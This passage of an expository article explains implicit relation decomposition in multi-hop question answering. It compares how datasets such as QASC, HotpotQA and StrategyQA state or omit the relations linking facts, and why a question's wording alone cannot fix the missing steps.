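# Implicit relation decomposition in multi-hop questions

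## What does a multi-hop question leave unsaid?

A multi-hop question is one whose answer depends on joining two or more separate facts. For example, finding the birthday of Radiohead's singer and songwriter requires knowing that he is Thom Yorke and knowing when Yorke was born. Researchers in question answering, the field that develops computer systems to answer questions in ordinary language, use multi-hop questions to test whether a system can combine facts. A single-fact question is a weaker test because the system may only need to find a sentence that resembles the question.

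The wording of the Radiohead question more or less shows the steps needed to answer it, which are to find the singer and then the birthday. Other multi-hop questions show far less. *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models* (Katz, Geva and Berant, 2022) gives the example "Does Santa Claus work during summer?" The answer depends on the date of a holiday, but the question mentions neither a holiday nor a date. *QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses the phrase "implicit relation decomposition" for the problem of working out how the facts connect when the question's wording does not show it.

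### Facts, hops and bridges

The simplest way to write down a fact is as a triple of a thing, a relation and another thing, such as "wind, used for, producing electricity". *HopWeaver* (2025), a paper on generating multi-hop questions by machine, represents facts this way. The relation is the middle term, which connects the two things. A hop is one step along a relation, from one thing to another.

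Two facts can form a chain when they share something. The shared thing is called the bridge concept, or the bridge entity if it is a named person, place or object. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi et al., 2018) explains "bridge entity" with the Radiohead question, where the bridge entity is Thom Yorke.

A decomposition is the list of simpler questions or relations that together answer the original question. In *Break It Down*, Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) write it as an ordered list in which a later step can refer to an earlier step's result by number. In that format, the Radiohead question becomes "return the singer and songwriter of Radiohead", followed by "return the birthday of #1". Composition is the reverse process of joining the facts found at each hop to derive the answer.

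A system usually has to find facts before it can join them. This step, called retrieval, picks out the texts or facts in a collection that bear on a question. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, treat question answering as retrieval followed by reading, which derives the answer from the retrieved material. The collection may be ordinary text or a knowledge graph, which is a store of triples. The things in a knowledge graph can be pictured as points and the relations as labelled lines, so a multi-hop question corresponds to a path along two or more lines. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPath*, search a medical graph with about 129,000 points and 8.1 million lines, and one of their example paths runs from a disease to a gene to a drug.

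A language model may also write out intermediate reasoning before it gives its answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

Researchers disagree on what counts as a hop, and Mavi and colleagues call the notion ambiguous. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), a study of errors in reasoning models, counts the distinct documents a model draws on, so two facts from one article make a single hop. Other work counts moves between paragraphs. For questions with unstated steps, counting relations is better because the reader has to supply the missing relations, and the count stays the same if an editor moves a sentence to another article.

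### The wind example

QASC, the collection that Khot and colleagues released, holds 9,980 multiple-choice questions on school science. Their opening example is "Differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?" The options include electricity production, erosion prevention and the transfer of electrons. Two facts lead to the answer:

- Differential heating of air produces wind.
- Wind is used for producing electricity.

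Joined, they give a third statement, that differential heating of air can be harnessed for electricity production.

A reader who knows some science may make this jump without noticing it. The reader thinks of something that uneven heating of air brings about, arrives at wind, and then recalls a use for wind. The question contains neither the word "wind" nor any word for "brings about". It does contain "harnessed for", which is close in meaning to "used for". But "harnessed for" connects the heating of air directly to electricity, without mentioning wind, while "used for" in the second fact connects wind to electricity.

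Khot and colleagues compare it with this rewording: "What can something produced by differential heating of air be used for?" They concede that the phrasing is awkward, but it is much easier to decompose because it states both relations and the word "something" stands in for wind. A program that knew some grammar but no science could split it into "What does differential heating of air produce?" and "What can that be used for?"

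The difference is easier to see in symbols. The expression $r(a, b)$ means that relation $r$ holds between $a$ and $b$.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In the wind example |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | the thing the question starts from | differential heating of air |
| $y$ | the bridge concept | wind |
| $z$ | the answer | electricity production |
| $r_S$ | the relation in the fact about $x$ and $y$ | produces |
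| $r_L$ | the relation in the fact about $y$ and $z$ | used for |
| $r_Q$ | the relation in the question | can be harnessed for |

(The letters S and L come from the way people wrote the questions: each writer received a "seed" fact and looked for a partner to it in a large collection of sentences.)

An explicit question, such as the awkward rewording, has the form

$$r_S(x, y) \wedge r_L(y, z)$$

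where $\wedge$ means "and". The wording supplies $x$, $r_S$ and $r_L$, and the solver looks for $y$ and $z$. An implicit question has only the form $r_Q(x, z)$. The solver must find $r_S$, $r_L$ and $y$ such that

$$r_S(x, y) \wedge r_L(y, z) \Rightarrow r_Q(x, z)$$

where the arrow means "implies". With the wind example filled in: if differential heating of air produces wind, and wind is used for electricity production, then differential heating of air can be harnessed for electricity production. Take away the particular things and what remains is a composition rule, which says that "produces" followed by "used for" implies "can be harnessed for". A solver needs the rule as well as the facts. Someone could have both sentences about wind on the desk and still fail to see that together they answer a question about harnessing.

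The implicit version takes more work because it has more unknowns. In the explicit version, the solver starts with a thing (differential heating of air) and a relation ("produces"), and only has to fill the remaining slot. In the implicit version, the solver starts with only the thing, so any fact about the heating of air could be the first step. The multiple-choice format helps somewhat, because each option is a candidate for $z$ and the solver can work inwards from both ends, but the solver still has to find the bridge and the two relations.

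### An unnamed bridge is not an unstated relation

Almost every multi-hop question leaves something out, and two kinds of omission are easy to confuse. Khot and colleagues give the question "Which government position was held by the lead actress of X?" The question doesn't name the actress, who is the bridge entity, so the solver has to find out who she is. The question is still explicit because it states both relations, "lead actress of" and "position held by", which tell the solver what to look for.

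A question can leave several bridge entities unnamed and still state every relation. Wolfson and colleagues decompose a question about the year an animated character debuted. The question identifies the character only by the actress who voices it, and the actress only by her role as Pearl Gallagher in a television sitcom, so two bridge entities in a row are unnamed. A system may well fail at one of the lookups, but a person who had never heard of the sitcom could still work through the question in order, because the wording contains every relation.

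In the wind question, the relation "produces" is missing, so the solver does not know what to look up. Only a missing relation makes a question implicit and creates the problem of implicit relation decomposition. The bridge in such a question is usually unnamed too, because naming it would leave only one hop. If the question had mentioned wind, the fact about wind and electricity alone would have answered it.

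Khot and colleagues checked by hand how often one omission occurs without the other. They took 50 questions from QASC and set aside 11 that did not depend on the intended pair of facts. Of the remaining 39, only 2 had both needed relations in the wording. In a sample of 50 chaining questions from HotpotQA, the collection with the Radiohead example, 47 did. The samples are small and the judges had built one of the two collections, but a few doubtful cases would not explain a gap this large.

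The same contrast appears in medicine. Kim and colleagues observe that general-knowledge questions tend to include their relations, with words like "wife" and "hometown", while biomedical questions tend to state only a goal. For example, explaining why metformin treats type 2 diabetes requires tracing a path from the drug through protein interactions to the body's production of glucose, but a question that mentions only the drug and the disease includes none of those steps.

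Terminology in this literature is not uniform. Kim and colleagues write three versions of each question, which they label explicit, implicit and bare. Their explicit version names the intermediate things as well as the relations, so the lead-actress question would not qualify. Their implicit version describes the intermediate things without naming them. Their bare version gives only a starting point and a type of answer, and comes closest to the wind question. A separate line of research uses "implicit" to describe a model that answers without writing a chain of thought. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) uses the word this way, but one of its examples, "Who is the teacher of the father of A?", contains both of its relations and is therefore an explicit question, whether or not the model writes out its reasoning.

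### New content words

Some implicit questions require a comparison instead of a chain like the one through wind. Katz and colleagues compare "Was Linnaeus alive when Darwin published Origin of Species?" with "Did Linnaeus edit Darwin's draft of Origin of Species?" Both require finding two dates and comparing them, but the second question doesn't mention time. Neither has a bridge concept, because only the comparison connects the fact about Linnaeus to the fact about the book. Katz and colleagues therefore define an implicit relation as a pair made up of a concept from the question and a relation the solver has to add, such as "Origin of Species" and its publication year.

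*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), which introduced StrategyQA, a collection of 2,780 yes/no questions, provides a test that covers both chains and comparisons. A question is explicit if its decomposition can be written using only words from the question, their inflections, and function words such as "if" and "of", and implicit if the steps need new content words.

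Two of their examples are clearly explicit under this test. "Are sharks faster than crabs?" breaks into how fast sharks are, how fast crabs are, and whether the first speed is higher, and the only content words needed are "sharks", "crabs" and a form of "fast". "Was Tom Cruise married to the female star of Inland Empire?" breaks into who the female star of Inland Empire is and whether Cruise was married to her. The star is an unnamed bridge, but that correctly has no effect on the result. The wind question is implicit. Its second step can use "harnessed" instead of "used", but its first step needs "produce" or an equivalent word, which doesn't appear in the question.

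Independent evidence supports the view that explicit questions contain their own decompositions. Wolfson and colleagues paid workers to decompose questions from ten existing collections under nearly the same restriction: they could use only the question's own words and their inflections, 66 function words, and references to earlier steps. Experts reviewed 500 of these decompositions and judged 97.4% correct. Geva and colleagues dropped the restriction for StrategyQA because their workers had to describe steps for which the question had no words.

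The third example, "Are more watermelons grown in Texas than in Antarctica?", is explicit if the test is taken literally. A solver can ask how many watermelons Texas grows, how many Antarctica grows, and which number is larger. That decomposition uses only the question's vocabulary and has the same structure as the one for sharks and crabs. Geva and colleagues nevertheless class the question as implicit, on the grounds that one reasons from the climate of Antarctica and the question does not mention climate.

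The two cases differ in whether anyone could answer the steps. Encyclopedias give the speeds of animals, but they are unlikely to give a harvest figure for Antarctica. Geva and colleagues met the same difficulty with the question in their title, "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" A worker might decompose it into listing the items Aristotle used and checking whether a laptop is among them. Geva and colleagues reject this decomposition because no one could carry out the first step from Wikipedia, their source of evidence. The test should therefore also require that the available facts can answer each step of the decomposition in the question's own words. The label then depends on those facts as well as on the wording. For example, a collection with farm statistics for every continent would make the watermelon question explicit.

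Even the number of hops in a question can depend on the collection of facts used to answer it. Khot and colleagues use the question "What can harm animals?", with the answer "pesticides", to explain how they checked the question writers' work. It reads like a question about a single fact. It needs two hops only because the available facts are that pesticides cause pollution and that air pollution harms animals. If the collection also stated that pesticides harm animals, the question would need only one.

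Geva and colleagues offer their test as a rule of thumb and call a precise definition "elusive", because people can word the same step in many ways. Still, two of them agreed reasonably well when they independently labelled 100 StrategyQA questions, with a kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). On average, they judged 82 of the questions to be implicit.

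## Why do some datasets spell out every hop while others do not?

The difference comes mainly from how the questions are written. The best-known explicit datasets were built by starting with a complete chain of facts and putting it into words. The writing tasks for QASC and StrategyQA were designed so that workers would not describe the chain.

### Questions written from a known chain

The most mechanical method starts from a knowledge graph. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, built ComplexWebQuestions from an older set of 4,737 simple questions. Each came with a formal query that finds its answer in Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. A program lengthened these queries. To make a chain, it replaced an entity in the query with a variable and added a triple that only that entity satisfies. For example, a river's name can become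 "the river that originates in Shannon Pot".

The program then turned the longer query into stiff English using 687 hand-written templates, such as "the author who wrote" followed by a title. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, rephrased the results into 34,689 questions. The templates had already put the added relations into words before the workers saw the questions.

Workers sometimes removed those words when rephrasing the questions, because they earned a bonus for wording that differed greatly from the machine's version. One machine-written question asked for movies that Leo Howard "plays in" and that are 113 minutes long. The worker wrote "Which Leo Howard movie lasts 113 minutes?", which no longer states that Howard acted in the movie.

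In *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (2017), Zhang, Dai and colleagues used only templates to write the basic version of MetaQA, a dataset of more than 400,000 questions about films. They defined 21 types of two-hop question, such as person to film to language, and 15 types of three-hop question. They wrote ten templates for each two-hop type, and a program filled them with names from the graph. *UniKGQA* (2022) counts 210 two-hop and 150 three-hop templates, all built from the same nine relations. For a second version, Zhang and colleagues varied the wording by machine-translating the questions into French and back, which keeps the meaning and therefore the path.

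Workers wrote HotpotQA's questions more freely, but with the facts in front of them. Yang and colleagues first tried giving workers arbitrary sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, but most sets didn't lead to meaningful questions. They then used hyperlinks, because when the opening paragraph of one article links to a second article, the subject of the second can usually serve as a bridge between the two. About three quarters of the time, a worker saw the opening paragraphs of two linked articles and wrote a question that needed both. The rest of the time, the worker wrote a question comparing two things of the same kind, such as two bands.

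A worker might have one paragraph about a basketball tournament and another about Buddy Hield, its most valuable player. The obvious way to ask about Hield's team without naming him is to describe him using the first paragraph, as "the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP". This description hides Hield, the bridge entity, but states the relation that leads to him.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built the *MuSiQue* dataset on this kind of substitution. They collected single-hop questions from five existing datasets and looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a named entity mentioned in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so that question can be paired with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" They discarded pairs that a model could answer without making the connection. Workers then read the remaining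 questions with their source paragraphs and merged each linked set into a single question. The dataset has 24,814 questions of two to four hops.

MuSiQue builds each multi-hop question from single-hop questions, so the decomposition exists before the question does. Researchers still use these decompositions. For example, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) splits 512 training questions of each length into their original single-hop questions.

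The table shows one question from each dataset. The words in italics are the ones in the question that state the relation.

| Dataset | Question | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexWebQuestions | "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" | Shannon Pot → *originates in* → a river | the river → *end of* → a place |
| MetaQA | "What are the main languages in David Mandel films?" | David Mandel → *films* → EuroTrip | EuroTrip → *languages in* → German |
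| HotpotQA | "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" | 2015 Diamond Head Classic → *MVP* → Buddy Hield | Buddy Hield → *play for* → Sacramento Kings |
| MuSiQue | "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" | Namibia → *first President of* → Sam Nujoma | Sam Nujoma → *succeeded* → Hifikepunye Pohamba |

The MetaQA question is the vaguest of the four. "David Mandel films" could mean films that Mandel wrote or films he directed, and the system Zhang and colleagues trained reached EuroTrip through either relation. The vagueness does little harm because there are only nine relations to choose from.

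A few questions in these datasets do leave a hop unstated. Trivedi and colleagues encouraged their workers to write short questions and make implicit inferences where they could. One result was "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Its decomposition has three steps, the second of which the question doesn't mention: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling.

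Yang and colleagues found something similar in 6 of 100 HotpotQA questions they classified by hand. One of the six is about which city a Marine Corps unit is located in. One paragraph places the unit at an air station and the other places the air station in Havelock, North Carolina, so a single "located in" covers both hops. In both examples the omitted step concerns location, and people skip such steps easily because a thing inside a place is also inside whatever contains that place.

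Questions written by programs can leave out relations too. *ConRAG* (2026) describes a class of questions in another dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, that merge two relations into one using 28 logical rules. For example, "father" followed by "father" becomes "paternal grandfather", and the question no longer mentions the man in between. These questions are only mildly implicit, because a dictionary would define "paternal grandfather" as the father of one's father and so supply the decomposition, whereas looking up "harnessed" would not lead anyone to "produces" or to wind.

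### Decompositions in the question's own words

If a question states its relations, a person should be able to decompose it without seeing the facts. Wolfson and colleagues relied on this when they built BREAK, a dataset of 83,978 decompositions of questions from ten datasets, including HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions. The workers who decomposed the questions saw only the question, so they did not know whether it was about a text, an image or a database.

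BREAK's format has the name Question Decomposition Meaning Representation, or QDMR. Each step performs one of 13 operations, which Wolfson and colleagues modelled on database queries. Some operations count, sort or compare. The one that matters most for chains is "project", which follows a relation from things already found to new things. Slightly simplified, its definition is

$$\text{project}(w, S) = \{\, o \mid r_w(e, o) \text{ for some } e \in S \,\}$$

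Here $S$ is the set of things an earlier step returned, $w$ is a phrase in the current step, and $r_w$ is the relation that $w$ expresses. The result is everything that stands in that relation to a member of $S$.

The actor who played Professor Sprout in the Harry Potter films also played a mother in a sitcom, and one HotpotQA question asks for the name of the daughter in that sitcom. BREAK decomposes the question into three steps. The first returns the actor, the second returns the "sitcom that #1 acted as a mother in", and the third returns the daughter's name.

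In the second step, $S$ contains the actor, and $w$ is the phrase about acting as a mother in a sitcom. The third step applies "project" again, starting from the sitcom.

The definition requires a phrase $w$ for every hop, and workers could build that phrase only from the question's own vocabulary and a short list of function words. For the wind question, the best they could have written is "return differential heating of air" followed by "return what #1 can be harnessed for". This decomposition is legal, but it only repeats the question in two lines, with a single relation from the heating to the answer and no mention of wind. Wolfson and colleagues define the format over an idealized database that contains every relation the question expresses. Such a database would already list what differential heating of air can be harnessed for, so the query would need no join.

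We can infer little about questions like those in QASC from the high quality of BREAK's decompositions, because Wolfson and colleagues drew on datasets whose questions mostly contain their own steps. They also designed the vocabulary rule for such questions.

### Cutting and copying

The first automatic decomposers relied even more on explicit wording, because they only had to find where to cut the question. Talmor and Berant trained a neural network to output a question type and two word positions. For "Where is the birthplace of the writer of Standup Shakespeare", it outputs the type "composition" and positions 5 and 9, counting "Where" as 0. The words in that range, "the writer of Standup Shakespeare", become the first question. The rest becomes "Where is the birthplace of VAR", and the answer to the first question replaces VAR.

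The system sent each part of a question to a web search engine and extracted answers from the results. Its top answer was correct for 27.5% of ComplexWebQuestions test questions with splitting, compared with 20.8% without it.

Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, applied the same idea to HotpotQA. Their system, DecompRC, rests on the observation that a sub-question usually needs only "copying and lightly editing" a stretch of the original. For a question with a bridge, the system chooses three positions in the question:

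$$(i_1, i_2, i_3) = \underset{i_1 \le i_2 \le i_3}{\arg\max}\; P_1(i_1)\, P_2(i_2)\, P_3(i_3)$$

where $P_j(i)$ is the probability that word $i$ is the $j$-th cutting point. The words between the first and third points form the first sub-question. The middle point shows where to change an article to "which". The second sub-question consists of everything outside the stretch, with a placeholder in the gap. The Diamond Head question therefore becomes "Which player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP?" and "Which team does ANS play for?", where ANS stands for the first answer.

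DecompRC also has patterns for cutting up comparisons and questions that ask for something meeting two conditions. It tries the patterns in parallel, and a separate scoring model picks the most convincing result. Min and colleagues needed only 400 hand-labelled questions to train the model to make the cuts, and the resulting sub-questions worked as well as ones written by people. So few examples were enough probably because the task is not hard when the question already spells out most of the steps.

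Copying fails on the wind question, "Differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?", because the question contains neither "produces" nor "wind". There are 165 ways to place three ordered cutting points among its nine words (points may fall on the same word), and none of them puts either missing word into a sub-question.

The Diamond Head question doesn't have this problem, even though it doesn't contain "Buddy Hield" either, because a copied sub-question asks for the player, and a system that answers it obtains the name. In the wind question, no stretch of words asks for the thing that the heating produces. The closest candidate is "differential heating of air", which doesn't ask for anything. A reading system given that phrase might happen to return "wind", but the decomposition would not have specified what to find.

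Even explicit questions cannot always be decomposed well using only their own words. Talmor and Berant examined 100 ComplexWebQuestions questions and found that a good decomposition would have to add words in 39% of cases. Their splitter added none, except to repeat one word when two conditions shared it.

### QASC: joining facts and dropping the link

Khot and colleagues wanted questions that such systems could not decompose. They began by hand-picking 928 "seed" facts from school science that each seemed likely to combine well with another fact. They also prepared 17 million sentences from the web for workers to search.

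Khot and colleagues gave each worker one seed fact and let the worker choose the second from the large collection, so that the two facts would combine naturally. HotpotQA's workers received both halves. Two facts that fit badly tend to produce a long question that describes how they connect.

Next, the worker combined the two facts into a single new statement and turned that statement into a question and an answer. A program checked each stage. Khot and colleagues illustrate the checks with the seed fact "pesticides cause pollution":

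| Stage | Rejected | Accepted | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a second fact | "Tigers are fierce and harmful animals" | "Air pollution harms animals" | It shares an important word with the seed fact |
| Combine the facts | "pollutants can harm animals" | "pesticides can harm animals" | It leaves out the word that the two facts share |
| Answer "What can harm animals?" | "pollution" | "pesticides" | The shared word does not come back |

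The worker also marked the words that linked the three statements. Anyone who struggled to find such links was advised to write a new combination or choose a different fact.

The worker then added wrong answers, and at least one of two question-answering programs had to get the question wrong. Five other workers tried each question. If two or more got it wrong or considered it unanswerable, Khot and colleagues removed it, which reduced 11,021 questions to 7,660. They later restored many of the removed questions when they replaced the answer options.

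The ban on the shared word removes the bridge concept. HotpotQA's workers also leave out the bridge, but they still state both relations. QASC's rules, as Khot and colleagues describe them, seem to permit this too. A worker could write "something that pesticides cause can harm animals", which states both relations without using the word "pollution".

Workers rarely wrote that way, probably because they had to state the combined fact before they wrote a question. The natural way to state it is a short sentence with one verb, such as "Pesticides can harm animals", which leaves out the relation "cause". A question made by rearranging that sentence leaves it out too.

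### StrategyQA: writing without the facts

Geva and colleagues argued that people who write questions from a long passage reuse its language. Wolfson and colleagues had noticed this in HotpotQA, where long stretches of a question often match the text. So StrategyQA's writers saw no passage. Each received the title of a popular Wikipedia article, such as "silk", with a short description, and was told whether the answer should be yes or no. They used their own knowledge and web searches to write a question, and listed the facts needed to answer it.

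A program then screened out questions with wording typical of explicit multi-hop questions, including those with several verbs. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" has two clauses, each with its own verb and one of the needed steps, while "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" has a single verb and leaves the comparison of dates unstated. Counting verbs is a crude test, but many explicit questions are easy to split into steps because they have several verbs.

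Two groups of language models also filtered the questions. A question failed if at least four of five fixed models answered it correctly, or if all three models in a second group did. Geva and colleagues retrained the second group after every thousand questions so that writers could not keep using a pattern that had worked. The filters rejected 3,305 questions, more than half of those submitted.

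The model filter may have rejected some good questions, because the answers are only yes or no, and five models guessing independently at random would get at least four right about 19% of the time. The filter also measures how hard a question is for those particular models, not whether it has unstated steps.

A separate worker wrote the decomposition, using the first worker's facts as a guide, and had to name a Wikipedia page where the answer to each step should appear. This requirement discouraged unanswerable steps, such as listing everything Aristotle used. It also encouraged workers to use words that were not in the question. For "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?", the steps ask what kind of battery the car has, what material is in it, what that material's melting point is, and whether a microwave can reach that temperature. "Material" and "temperature" are new words, and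 "melting point" turns the verb "melt" into a property that someone can look up. Three more workers then searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered each step. The whole process cost $4 per question, compared with an average of 11 cents for ComplexWebQuestions. The two prices cover different amounts of annotation, but they help explain why StrategyQA has 2,780 questions and the template-based datasets have tens or hundreds of thousands.

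### How large is the difference?

In the most direct measurement, Khot and colleagues counted by hand and found that both relations were stated in 47 of 50 chain questions from HotpotQA and 2 of 39 from QASC. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals are still far apart, at about 83% to 99% for HotpotQA and about 1% to 17% for QASC.

Two of StrategyQA's creators labelled a sample of 100 of its questions. On average, they judged 81 to be both multi-step and implicit, with a 95% interval of roughly 72 to 88. They judged another 14.5 to be multi-step but explicit, so about one question in seven passed the filters despite stating its steps openly. StrategyQA has no matching count of stated relations, and its 81% is not the counterpart of QASC's 37 out of 39.

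Implicit questions also tend to be shorter. Geva and colleagues report an average of 9.6 words for StrategyQA's training questions, 13.7 for HotpotQA and 15.8 for ComplexWebQuestions. The ComplexWebQuestions figure is uncertain, because Talmor and Berant give 13.18 words for the questions people wrote and 16 for the machine-written versions, but StrategyQA's questions are the shortest either way. Stating a relation adds words. The wind question, for example, goes from nine words to twelve when reworded explicitly. But length is weak evidence of implicitness, since a yes/no question may be short for other reasons.

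Subject matter could explain part of the contrast between HotpotQA and QASC, a factor Khot and colleagues also mention. School science has many general relations, such as "causes" and "used for", that combine into other familiar relations, while the relations in encyclopedia facts about named people often don't. English has no everyday verb for the connection between a tournament and the team that its best player later joined, so a question writer has to spell it out. Where an everyday relation exists, as with the Marine unit and its city, HotpotQA's workers sometimes left out the middle step too.

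StrategyQA suggests that subject matter is not the main cause. Its questions rely on Wikipedia, as HotpotQA's do, and many concern named people and things. But its writers, who worked from a title instead of two paragraphs, produced mostly implicit questions.

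## Why can the wording not settle the missing relations?

The grammar of a question determines what an answer must establish, but not how to establish it. When a writer leaves out a relation, several relations could fill the gap, and which one works depends on facts about the world and on the sources the solver can consult. But people tend to choose the same one, which limits how much we can conclude from this argument.

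### What grammar supplies

A parser, which is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, can turn "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" into

$$\text{use}(\text{Aristotle}, \text{laptop})$$

This statement correctly represents what the question means, and if it is true, the answer is yes. But nothing in it points to the dates most people would use to answer. The explicit version, "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", has a different grammatical structure and does point to dates, yet Geva and colleagues answer both questions with the same steps.

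Questions with the same structure can also need different steps. StrategyQA includes "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?" and "Can Larry King's ex-wives form a water polo team?" Both consist of "can", a subject, a verb and an object. The battery question requires a melting point and a temperature. For the water polo question, the obvious approach is to count the ex-wives and compare the total with the size of a team. A solver has to know that melting depends on temperature and that a team needs a certain number of players, and parsing the questions doesn't provide either fact.

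*Learning to Explain* (Jhamtani and Clark, 2020) gives the example "Does a suit of armor conduct electricity?" One way to answer it is to find out what armor is made of. The question doesn't mention materials, so anyone who answers it this way must already know that conducting electricity depends on the material.

### Several routes to one relation

The formula for implicit questions, $r_S(x, y) \wedge r_L(y, z) \Rightarrow r_Q(x, z)$, holds in only one direction. The two facts on the left are enough to establish the statement on the right, but that statement does not identify them, since other pairs of facts might also establish it.

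In the 39 QASC questions that depended on the intended facts, Khot and colleagues sorted the relations into 16 broad types, such as "causes" and "performs", and found 25 different composition rules. The table shows two rules that both end in "causes".

| Question and answer | The two facts | Composition rule |
|---|---|---|
| "What can trigger immune response?" Transplanted organs | The cells of transplanted organs carry antigens; antigens trigger an immune response | located + causes ⇒ causes |
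| "What forms caverns by seeping through rock and dissolving limestone?" Carbon dioxide in groundwater | Carbon dioxide in water creates carbonic acid; carbonic acid in groundwater forms caverns | causes + causes ⇒ causes |

Both questions ask for a cause. In the cavern question, the solver joins one cause to another, but the immune question requires the solver to think about what is located on the organ, and the word "trigger" doesn't indicate that location matters.

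With 16 types of relation, there are 16 × 16 = 256 ordered pairs. The fact about antigens is also in reverse order, because QASC's sentence starts with the antigens and then gives their location. If a solver may follow each relation in either direction, there are up to 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs. The solver must also choose a bridge concept.

These totals exaggerate the difficulty, because most pairs don't imply anything useful. Khot and colleagues found an average of 1.6 rules for each relation that appeared in a question, so a solver who already knew the rules would usually have one or two pairs to try. The question's relation can also narrow the choice. In both rows of the table, one of the two facts has the same type of relation as the question. If that were always true, only 31 of the 256 pairs would remain for any question.

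But 1.6 is probably too low for QASC as a whole, because it comes from only 39 questions. At least 11 of the 25 rules must have appeared only once, since otherwise the rules would account for more than 39 questions. A small sample with many one-off cases usually leaves out others. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the share of one-off cases as the chance that the next case will be new. Here, the chance that the next question would need a new rule is at least 28%.

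Some family relations have more routes than others. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultihopQA and lists the 28 composition rules behind its merged questions. "Paternal grandfather" has one route, through the father to his father. "Sibling" has three, because a sibling can be a child of the same father, a child of the same mother, or a sibling of another sibling. Four of the 23 relations that the rules produce have more than one route.

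Jhamtani and Clark counted routes at the sentence level. For each of QASC's 9,980 questions, a search program collected up to ten pairs of sentences that might support the correct answer, and three workers judged each pair. The workers accepted 25,947 of the 98,780 pairs, or about 2.6 per question. The search found no valid pair for about 24% of the questions, so the rest averaged about 3.4.

Some of these pairs probably express the same idea in different words, so we can't tell from the count how many different relations would work. The workers' agreement was also only fair, with a kappa of 0.37. Still, the count shows that the pair of facts recorded in QASC is often one of several that would support the answer, so a system that finds a different pair has not necessarily made a mistake.

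### The right steps depend on the source

Listing everything Aristotle used and looking for a laptop would follow the question's grammar, but Wikipedia has no such list. It does record that Aristotle died in 322 BC and that the first laptops appeared in the early 1980s. The solver can then apply this rule:

$$\text{died}(a, t_1) \wedge \text{invented}(b, t_2) \wedge t_1 < t_2 \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{use}(a, b)$$

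where $\neg$ means "not". Someone who died before an object existed did not use it.

This rule can only produce the answer "no". Geva and colleagues also mention a question about whether Justin Bieber owns a Zune, a music player that Microsoft launched in 2006. It has almost the same structure as the Aristotle question, but Bieber was 12 when the Zune went on sale, so the dates only show that he could have owned one. To find out whether he does, someone would have to check his belongings, and Wikipedia doesn't list those either.

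A solver therefore can't tell from the form of the question whether comparing dates will work, and may have to look up the dates to find out. People who already know the answer have an advantage in choosing the steps. Geva and colleagues had experts review 100 StrategyQA decompositions written by people who knew the answers. The experts judged that 11% might depend on that knowledge, meaning that someone without it might not have chosen those steps.

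If archaeologists discovered a complete inventory of Aristotle's belongings, the decomposition that follows the question's grammar would start to work, even though the wording had not changed. The right decomposition therefore depends on both the question and the source.

BREAK's format avoids this dependence only by assuming an ideal database. The assumption does little harm for Wolfson and colleagues' example "Who is the head coach of the Los Angeles Lakers?", because real sources record who coaches a team. It fails for the Aristotle question, because the ideal database would contain the relation "use" between people and objects, and the whole question would be a single lookup.

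The number of hops depends on the source too, as it did for the question about pesticides:

| Question | Source | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Did Aristotle use a laptop? | Ideal database with a "use" relation | Look up one fact |
| Did Aristotle use a laptop? | Wikipedia | Look up two dates and compare them |
| Who is the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter? | Wikidata, a public knowledge graph | Follow "father" twice |
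| Who is the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter? | A family tree that labels grandfathers | Look up one fact |

Ho and colleagues ran into this problem when they built their dataset. They considered a rule that derives a person's nationality from the place of birth and the country that contains it, which takes two hops in a knowledge graph. But most Wikipedia paragraphs about people state the person's nationality, so a reader with the text would need only one hop. The rule rarely passed their checks, and they left it out.

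A question can also need more facts than it seems to. Qi, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Open-Domain Questions of Varying Reasoning Steps from Text*, give the example "In which U.S. state was Facebook founded?" It seems to ask for a single fact, but no English Wikipedia page answers it in its main text. They concluded that a system should not assume a fixed number of steps. Their system searches, adds the most promising paragraph to what it has already found, tries to answer, and searches again if it can't. To test it, they combined existing one-step and two-step questions with 530 new ones that need at least three Wikipedia pages.

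Even an explicit question can become implicit if the source lacks a fact. Suppose a graph doesn't record someone's father but does record the mother and her husband. Answering a question that names the relation "father" would then require going through the mother, whom the question doesn't mention, and her husband might be a stepfather.

Recent knowledge graph systems try to handle such gaps. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) instructs a language model to look for a direct link first and to search for longer paths only if that link is missing. In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) built a system that recovers missing paths from patterns in the rest of the graph. On incomplete graphs, it did better than comparable methods not trained for the task, including on ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions mostly state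 their relations. The advantage held with several language models, so a stronger model did not make up for the missing facts.

### Rules that hold only most of the time

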